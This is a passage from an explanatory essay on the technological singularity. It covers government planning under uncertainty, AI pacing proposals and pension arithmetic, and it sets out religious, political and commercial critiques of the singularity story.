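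The council's reasoning works for measures that are useful at any level of AI, such as securing computer systems. It works less well for measures that matter mainly if superintelligence is coming and that take many years to prepare, such as an agreement between rival countries, because the government would need plenty of warning. President Obama expected some warning. He told Wired that general intelligence might take three to five decades, if it came at all, and that later generations would "be able to see it coming".

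Researchers told the council to watch for three signs: a robot as good as a person at the full range of housework, a single AI method doing work that had needed several, and AI that could carry what it learned from one task to another. Ten years later, the last two have largely appeared, since one language model can write essays, program computers and prove theorems. Robots still can't match people across the full range of housework, so a government that watched only for the first sign would have missed the progress on the other two.

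### Japan's targets for 2050

Japan's government has set itself many of the same targets without relying on the singularity story. Under its Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious research, it adopted several goals in 2020 that could have come from one of Kurzweil's books:

- By 2050, people will be free from the limits of body, brain, space and time.
- By 2050, AI robots will learn and act by themselves alongside people.
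- By 2050, doctors will predict diseases very early and intervene before they develop.
- By 2040, people will be able to enjoy life without health worries until the age of 100.

None of the goals contains the word "singularity", and their details are more practical than their headings. Freedom from the limits of the body mostly means remote-controlled robots, or "avatars", which would let an old or disabled person work from home. One aim for 2030 is for a single operator to run at least ten avatars on one task as quickly and accurately as one avatar. The reason for the programme is that Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, so the country needs more work from fewer people.

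Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045 by extending a curve that supposedly continues whatever any one government does, whereas Japan set 2050 as a target for research that its government funds. If the researchers miss the target, Japan will have spent the money but still learned something, and it can plan its pensions without assuming that they will succeed.

### "Super Intelligence" and pacing in 2026

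In January 2026 the Trump administration's Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the way industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and the economists ask whether AI will cause a second such split. Their comparison puts the focus on who gets ahead, whereas the idea of a singularity raises the question of whether anyone stays in control. Accordingly, they describe policies for faster innovation, more infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual economic report in April, repeats the comparison and the policies.

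The council touched on the singularity when it stated that AI able to do everything people do would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but it put such AI outside the scope of its analysis. The last row of a table of economic estimates gives the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 figure of at least 45 percent, directly below another study's range of 20 to 45 percent. As noted under the table, Hanson's figure is growth per year, while the other study's range is total growth over ten years. A 45 percent gain over ten years is about 3.8 percent a year, whereas 45 percent growth every year would make the economy 41 times as large in ten years.

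The council also gave too much weight to the investment boom. It calculated that spending on AI had raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and thought this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates, which put AI's total effect after ten years at between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. But those estimates are of long-run economic gains, and a boom in building data centres can end before they have made anyone more productive.

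On 29 September, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In January, the same administration's economists had defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Under the order, the term also covers simple systems such as spam filters, so officials now need another term for AI that surpasses human intelligence.

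The accord's commitments are voluntary and fairly ordinary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These measures would be sensible for any powerful product, and people can support them without believing in a singularity.

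Proposals to pace AI development have much more in common with the older idea. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

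The wait targets the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, and it would slow a fast loop more than a slow one. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, with a new system every six months, a small gain in capability takes about 1.9 years to double. Adding 60 to 90 days to each cycle would stretch that to between 2.5 and 2.9 years. The same wait would make a monthly cycle three to four times as long, but a yearly cycle only about a sixth to a quarter longer. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly if the explosion never came. It would not stop an explosion, though, because each improvement would still lead to a larger one.

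Amodei's proposal keeps two parts of the older story, I. J. Good's loop and the fear that machines will outrun human control. It does not depend on a merger with machines, a date in 2045 or an unforeseeable future. It also rejects Vinge's view that bans are useless because someone else will always go ahead. Vinge may have been too pessimistic about AI, since only a few companies can afford the largest data centres, and a government can watch them far more easily than the thousands of nanotechnology projects Kurzweil described. Monitoring could become harder as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A government's oversight also stops at its borders, so the signatories of the open letter were right to ask for an international effort.

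Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Amodei's company could afford the audits more easily than a new one, but the wait would also hold back the companies with the strongest models, including his own.

### Planning without a forecast

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can see past the singularity rules out any advice about it, even the advice to prepare. If the future were completely unpredictable, no measure would be more likely to help than to do harm. Anyone who recommends a policy must therefore assume that the future is partly predictable. Jack Clark's IMF lecture and the Dallas Fed's chart both rest on that assumption.

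A government can ignore the claim until the evidence is stronger. Most bold predictions about technology fail, and waiting does no harm if this one does too, but if the claim is true, the government will be late in starting measures that take years to set up.

A government can also bet on a date, but dated forecasts have done badly so far. Kennedy's fifth stage was supposed to start in 2020. The economy has not followed Kurzweil's timetable either. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites a forecast from his 2001 essay that US growth would exceed 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, that happened only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Even if a date is right within a few years, a government that has made irreversible decisions because of it may struggle during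 those years.

The remaining option is to choose measures that help in several futures. The European experts tried this in 2004, when they wrote four scenarios for Europe in 2020 and looked for research that would be worth funding in all of them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) take a related approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask how a government's priorities, whatever they are now, should change if superintelligence were coming, without arguing that it is likely.

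Bostrom and his colleagues use economic equality as an example. Some people think governments should do a great deal about it and others very little. They look for reasons that would move both sides in the same direction from wherever they start, without trying to settle the disagreement. They find fairly clear reasons for more work on AI safety and for better ways for rivals to reach agreements, because developers racing to be first may skip tests that slow them down. A sceptic can accept these conclusions as a form of insurance and decide how much to spend on it.

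This method cannot settle every question. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who hope AI will save them from ageing have a reason to want superintelligence soon, while the risk of extinction is a reason to take more care. A government can know that both considerations become stronger and still not know how fast to go. Some measures are also valuable in one future and wasteful in another. Blocking a training run might prevent a disaster, or it might just delay an AI that would be good at medical research. For such decisions, officials have to judge how likely the danger is. They can still agree in advance on what evidence would justify acting, which is easier before a particular company has billions of dollars at stake.

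### Pensions and public debt

The US government has promised its retired citizens pensions and health care that its present taxes will not cover. About two decades ago, the economist Arnold Kling considered what would happen if Kurzweil was right about growth. FAI reproduces the four futures he described, which depend on whether human-level AI arrives and whether the government cuts benefits.

| | AI transforms the economy | AI does not |
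| --- | --- | --- |
| Government cuts benefits | "Capitalist Utopia": careful households easily save for old age | Fairly low growth |
| Government keeps benefits | "Affordable Welfare State": growth pays the debts | Economic and political collapse |

Kling also proposed a test for 2025. If output per person was by then more than five times what it had been when he wrote, growth would have outpaced the cost of benefits, and the country could easily pay off its debts. This would have required output per person to grow by about 8.4 percent a year for 20 years.

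The predicted fivefold increase in output per person did not happen. FAI puts the figure at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a rise of about 60 percent. Even that is probably too high, because the $44,000 appears not to be adjusted for inflation. In constant dollars the rise was nearer 30 percent. A government that had relied on the fivefold increase would not have had enough money to pay its bills.

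Kurzweil's defence is that GDP misses most of what computers give people. In his 2024 book, he values the time American adults spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage and gets $287 billion, far more than the company earned from them. He may be right that people are better off than GDP suggests but, as FAI argues, AI can rescue public finances only if it produces income or sales that the government can tax. AI might even make the problem worse if better games and entertainment led people to work less.

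Rapid growth in taxable income might not be enough either. Social Security, the US public pension system, gets most of its money from a tax on wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all the gains go to owners of capital, so the wage tax would raise hardly any more money. Congress would have to tax profits or wealth to collect a share of the gains.

Suppose a country's debt equals 100 percent of its annual output, it pays 2 percent interest after inflation, and it borrows 3 percent of output every year to pay for pensions, on top of the interest. It can close this gap by raising taxes or cutting benefits, or it can wait for AI to speed up growth. The table compares ordinary growth of 2 percent with growth of 5.4 percent, the rate in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario.

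| Plan | Debt after 20 years, 2 percent growth | Debt after 20 years, 5.4 percent growth | Years of sacrifice in the boom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore AI and close the gap for good | 100% | 52% | 20 |
| Bet on AI and leave the gap open | 160% | 97% | 0 |
| Close the gap until growth has stayed above 5 percent for three years | 100% | 92% | 3 |

The third plan does as well as the first if the boom never comes, and it spares people 17 years of unnecessary sacrifice if it does. It leaves more debt than the first plan at the end of a boom only because it lets people enjoy the boom. The bet spares people just three more years of sacrifice than the third plan and, without a boom, leaves the country with 60 percentage points more debt.

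The three-year condition matters because growth is erratic, and a government that cancelled its tax rises after one good quarter would often mistake normal variation for a lasting change. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly US data from late 2020 to 2025 and found that a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5 percent would be quite normal, while one at 10 percent would be strong evidence of a change. Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months should therefore be easy to check.

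Even if the boom came, higher interest rates could offset its benefits. Rates would probably rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, while companies want to borrow more to build data centres and robots. If the country in the example had to pay 5.4 percent on all its debt, the bet would leave it owing 160 percent of output despite the boom. Governments that already have 30-year debt at low fixed rates would be better protected.

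The longer lives promised in the singularity story would also make pensions more expensive. Someone who retires at 65 and dies at 85 draws a pension for 20 years. Halving death rates at every age would add about eight years of life, which would raise the lifetime cost of that pension by 40 percent. Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands already link the retirement age to life expectancy, so their governments do not have to guess whether medicine will lengthen lives. The link would work less well if lives lengthened very quickly, because Denmark, for example, gives people about 15 years' notice of each increase in the retirement age.

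## Criticism of the singularity as a religious, political and commercial story

Engineers and economists who doubt the singularity mostly argue that self-improvement will stall or that people will adopt AI slowly. Other critics ask why people tell this story, who gains when others believe it, and whether anyone should want it to come true. Some of these critics expect AI to become very powerful, so better AI would not prove them wrong.

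### A technological apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) compared popular books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He found three elements in both: alienation from the world as it is, hope for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. In the technological version, the human body makes this world frustrating, the new world is virtual, and people enter it by moving their minds into machines. They become immortal because a software mind can be copied endlessly.

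Kurzweil hopes to re-create his dead father, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (not Amodei's essay of the same title). In the chapter, Kurzweil accepts that philosophers could deny that the copy was his father, but argues that it would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive.

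In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist James Hughes (2012) adds the idea of a chosen few to the comparison. He finds that most people who look forward to the singularity expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence, while others are left behind. Hans Moravec wrote that a being that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on "slow Earth". Hughes himself supports transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology, and he founded an institute with Nick Bostrom to study it.

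Some believers in the singularity welcome the comparison with religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association matches the singularity with the Millennium, and longer lives with resurrection. Kurzweil put a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in his 2005 book. Most believers reject the comparison angrily, according to Hughes. They reply that people would cause the singularity, that its outcome is uncertain, that nobody would take revenge on unbelievers, and that they base their forecasts on evidence. They also deny that insiders would have any privilege, which is harder to reconcile with Moravec's warning.

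The resemblance doesn't show that the forecast is false. Hopes that began in religion sometimes come true by ordinary means. Hughes points out that the Marquis de Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin all thought that people would eventually conquer disease and death. They were largely right about the diseases that killed children, though more than two centuries later people still haven't conquered death. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay defending Silicon Valley's futurists, reports that for most of history only about half of all children lived to 15, and that 96 percent do now.

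The comparison with religious prophecy gives people a reason to start out sceptical. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in 1844, and many other groups have set dates that passed without incident. If all people knew about a forecast was that it promised a total transformation within the believers' lifetimes, they should bet against it. But they know much more than that about AI. Its developers already have partial results, including computer-checked proofs of famous theorems, while Miller's followers had none. Nobody has comparable evidence for moving a mind into a machine or stopping ageing, so the long record of failed hopes should count for more in those cases.

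The religious comparison may also help explain why these predictions go together. Engineers have little technical reason to put a language model and an injection for glaucoma in the same forecast. But people who grew up with the idea of an apocalypse already know a story in which a higher mind, a new body and a new world arrive together. Parallels between texts can't prove that Kurzweil's list came from that story, and he justifies the list with the growth curves instead.

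In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes argues that millennial thinking can lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and to become fatalistic about them. Many religious people believe prophecy will unfold whatever anyone does, and he finds the same attitude among those who say that wars, bans and energy crises will hardly slow technology. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) reports his conclusion that millennial hope can still motivate useful work if people avoid its typical errors.

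Readers can check whether a particular person makes these errors. Kurzweil seems to make one when he grades his own predictions generously. Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to judge. Hughes called Yudkowsky's plan to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect people from hostile ones "messianic" and a form of magical thinking. But Yudkowsky has since called for an indefinite pause in AI research, which a fatalist would have little reason to do.

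In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends Geraci's comparison to today's AI utopians and to the "doomers" who expect AI to destroy humanity. Both groups expect a final break but disagree about how it ends. The comparison describes their stories fairly, but it doesn't help decide which group is right.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, who wrote the European report of 2004 on converging technologies, criticizes statements that begin with a technology that might exist one day and end with something people must do about it now. He argues in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) that such statements end up treating a possibility as a fact.

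One of his examples concerns life extension: if science can extend life indefinitely, then objecting to the research is tantamount to murder. Nordmann accepts a more careful version, in which doctors who could already stop ageing would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. To get from there to an accusation against today's objectors, someone has to assume four more things:

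1. Doctors can stop ageing at all.
2. They can do it soon enough to help people now alive.
3. This particular research will lead to the treatment.
4. The objection will delay it.

Even if each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 6 percent. Nordmann adds that people have a limited amount of ethical concern and should not waste it on implausible futures.

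Defenders of speculation reply that an unlikely event can still be worth preparing for, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Suppose a $1 billion project has one chance in 1,000 of bringing a cure for ageing forward by a year, and that about 40 million people a year die of age-related causes. On average, the project would postpone 40,000 deaths at $25,000 each. That is reasonable value, although the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If the chance were one in 100,000, each postponed death would cost $2.5 million. The reply is correct in principle, but applying it requires a rough estimate of the probability, and Nordmann complains that people skip that step.

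His example from brain interfaces shows how poorly a trend may predict the future. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. By the same count, speech runs at about 6,400 bits a minute. Patients would have reached that speed in about 2013 if the rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would not reach it until about 2675 if the rate kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year.

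Both calculations fit the two data points perfectly, and both were far off. In 2023 Stanford's speech implant let a woman communicate at more than a third of normal speaking speed, though with many errors. Nordmann was too pessimistic in seeing no path from controlling a device by concentration to communication resembling speech. But the implant decoded her attempts to speak, not her thoughts, a distinction he had insisted on.

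Nordmann was more clearly wrong about AI. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that ruling out human-level AI by 2050 was a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this reasoning to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof. Twenty years later, Bostrom's advice looks sensible, and ethicists who took it had a head start.

Nordmann said that critics need not judge how plausible a distant future is, because they can examine any vision that researchers are already getting money to pursue. Superintelligence now easily meets that criterion, but the nanorobots that Kurzweil expects to connect brains to computers barely meet it.

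### The ideologies behind general AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarianism is belief in the singularity. Effective altruism is a movement to do good as effectively as possible, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously.

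In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. They say that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, divides the history into two waves. Eugenicists in the first tried to control who had children, and those in the second hoped to improve people through genetic technology.

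Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Hughes replies that nearly all transhumanists today oppose any control over people's decisions to have children. He traces their ideas to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics.

A historical link to eugenics is weak evidence against an idea. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, and nobody rejects regression for that reason. The history matters more when an idea still relies on one of the eugenicists' assumptions. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence as if it were a single quantity, and many forecasts of superintelligence similarly put people and machines on one scale.

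Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they held one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Both believe that AI will largely determine the future, but a medieval peasant who had never heard of elections would also think that Republicans and Democrats agree on nearly everything. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is factual, since anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

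Gebru and Torres make a practical argument that does not depend on history. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. The hospital tool predicted only sepsis, so outside researchers could measure how often it failed. A general model may advise a patient, write a contract and control a robot, and no tester can list all its uses in advance.

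This is a serious problem, but building only narrow tools has drawbacks too. Much of the scientific progress of 2026 came from general models, and a company that built only narrow tools would have to know in advance which ones scientists needed. A narrow purpose also makes good testing possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Hospitals widely adopted the sepsis tool before anyone outside had tested it.

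### Who would gain from a singularity

Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that most researchers treat hostile AI as a technical problem and neglect the political one. Engineers ask how to make a machine follow its programmer's goals, but seldom question the economy that shapes those goals. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks an open free market gives AI the best chance of serving human interests.

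Pueyo, an ecologist, tests that view with a thought experiment. He supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem and that governments leave almost everything to markets. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep, which are:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Companies that keep more of their revenue will outgrow the rest, whatever anyone intends. Competition therefore pushes wages down to what people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines are cheaper. It also pushes down payments to owners, because a company that pays its shareholders nothing can reinvest more. Eventually companies would sell mostly to one another, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting any human being, including the rich.

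Bostrom argued that total output would be so enormous that even a tiny share of it would make everyone wealthy. Pueyo answers that this argument fails if food stays scarce. If a worker's income tripled while machines competed for land and energy and drove food prices up tenfold, the worker could buy only 30 percent as much food as before.

His argument depends on governments doing almost nothing, but shareholders can insist on dividends and voters can demand taxes on companies. Part of his point is that politics would decide who benefits, even if every machine did what its programmers wanted. He finds some hope in the danger to owners, because it gives powerful people a reason to support change.

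Pueyo favors degrowth, meaning a smaller economy with more sharing. His argument about income supports taxes and public ownership more directly than it supports a smaller economy. His ecological argument supports degrowth better. He points out that even clean fusion power ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy. After six doublings they would use about 1,250, and unless they moved industry off the planet, the heat alone would warm it about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide they have added to the air so far. Six doublings would take about 210 years at 2 percent growth, but only six years in a robot economy that doubled its energy use every year. This limit would not prevent a singularity from starting, but it could stop one soon afterward.

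### The commercial interest in calling it inevitable

Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* that technology billionaires offer a kind of salvation that suits their businesses. If technology will solve every problem, the best thing anyone can do is build more of it, and anyone who objects is an obstacle. Hughes had noticed a smaller version of this at Singularity University, where entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars to meet investors and hear that their inventions were the key to the coming abundance.

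In an Atlantic article quoted by Religion News Service, Becker also criticizes the pessimists, arguing that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who think it will solve everything. He applies this even to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Warning that superintelligence could kill everyone implies that it would be powerful, which may attract investors. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban it, and AI companies would lose most of their value if governments agreed.

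Company heads benefit when people think the change is inevitable. Investors are afraid of missing it, customers hurry to adopt the products, and opponents may decide that resistance is pointless. This is a good reason to check what executives say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters and the public, most of whom had nothing to sell.

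The claim of inevitability is weaker than the claim of fast progress, because some of the same people ask governments to slow AI down. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be pointless if nobody could change the pace. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture means that even these requests may be self-interested, so it matters how much a particular rule would cost different companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.02 percent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year, and 20 percent from one that earns $50 million. A law that required the same audit of every company would therefore protect the large one.

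Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller developers, but it is hard to set the right threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That exempts most small companies, but also most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A threshold based on what models can do would match the danger better, though someone would have to test small companies' models to find out which ones crossed it.

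### Human dignity and the choice to refuse

Bill Joy accepted much of the forecast but wanted people everywhere to give up the most dangerous research. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", his 2000 article for Wired, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. A single engineered virus, for example, can cause a pandemic.

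Joy pointed out that the United States had already given up biological weapons. This shows that a powerful country can abandon a technology, but also how hard it is to check that others have done the same. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and secretly built up a huge programme. AI would also be harder to give up. A country loses little when it stops turning diseases into weapons, but an AI that could help design a plague might also help design the vaccine.

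The Catholic Church has approached the same choice in terms of human dignity. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its signing date as 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. *Rerum Novarum* responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending workers' right to organize and to earn a living wage, but it did not ask anyone to give up machines. The date suggests that the present pope also sees the new technology mainly as a question of what people owe one another.

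On 30 October the pope told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. If the law held an AI itself responsible for wrongly refusing someone medical treatment, for example, the company that sold it might escape liability, and the AI would have no money of its own to pay the victim. The concern about responsibility applies whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent, so the pope doesn't need to take a position on the singularity.

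Defenders of human enhancement ask what people should safeguard. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, whom Nordmann quotes, says of farming, plumbing and clothes, "They are all attempts by us to transcend our nature." The Christian philosopher Pico della Mirandola made a similar point in 1486, when he imagined God telling humanity that it had no fixed nature and could take whatever form it chose. Brennan gives more everyday examples, including the ventilators that keep disabled people alive and a cheap daily pill that makes Brennan's own life livable.

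Nordmann answers that plumbing and eyeglasses help people with limited bodies manage in the world, whereas enhancement, as transhumanists use the word, would remove the limits. Noland Arbaugh's implant is an aid like eyeglasses, since it lets a paralysed man use a computer, while Kurzweil's merged mind, almost all of it artificial, would be enhancement. The distinction is useful because companies often present such aids as a step towards enhancement, and people can support one without wanting the other. It is less clear for ageing, because a drug that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia would treat ordinary illnesses but might also let people live to 130.

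Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord proposed a test for objections to human enhancement. Anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, that person should explain why the present level is the best one, or else suspect that they simply prefer things as they are. The same test applies to lifespan. Few people today would want to return to the life expectancy of 1900, so it would be odd if today's were exactly right.

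Nordmann replies that this treats a person as a set of traits that can be increased one at a time. He doubts that anyone could say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi, and wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis might start fighting. This is a good objection to redesigning character or intelligence, but it is much less convincing against an extra ten healthy years, which most people can easily imagine and would accept.

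Even someone who wants an enhancement may have reason to fear a world in which it is common. Suppose that a brain implant halved surgeons' errors. Patients would ask for surgeons who had one, and hospitals and insurers would require it. Some philosophers already argue that people have a moral duty to enhance themselves. Hughes and other left-wing transhumanists would regulate such devices for safety and provide them through public health care, so that nobody missed out for lack of money, but a surgeon who preferred an unaltered brain would still have to find other work.
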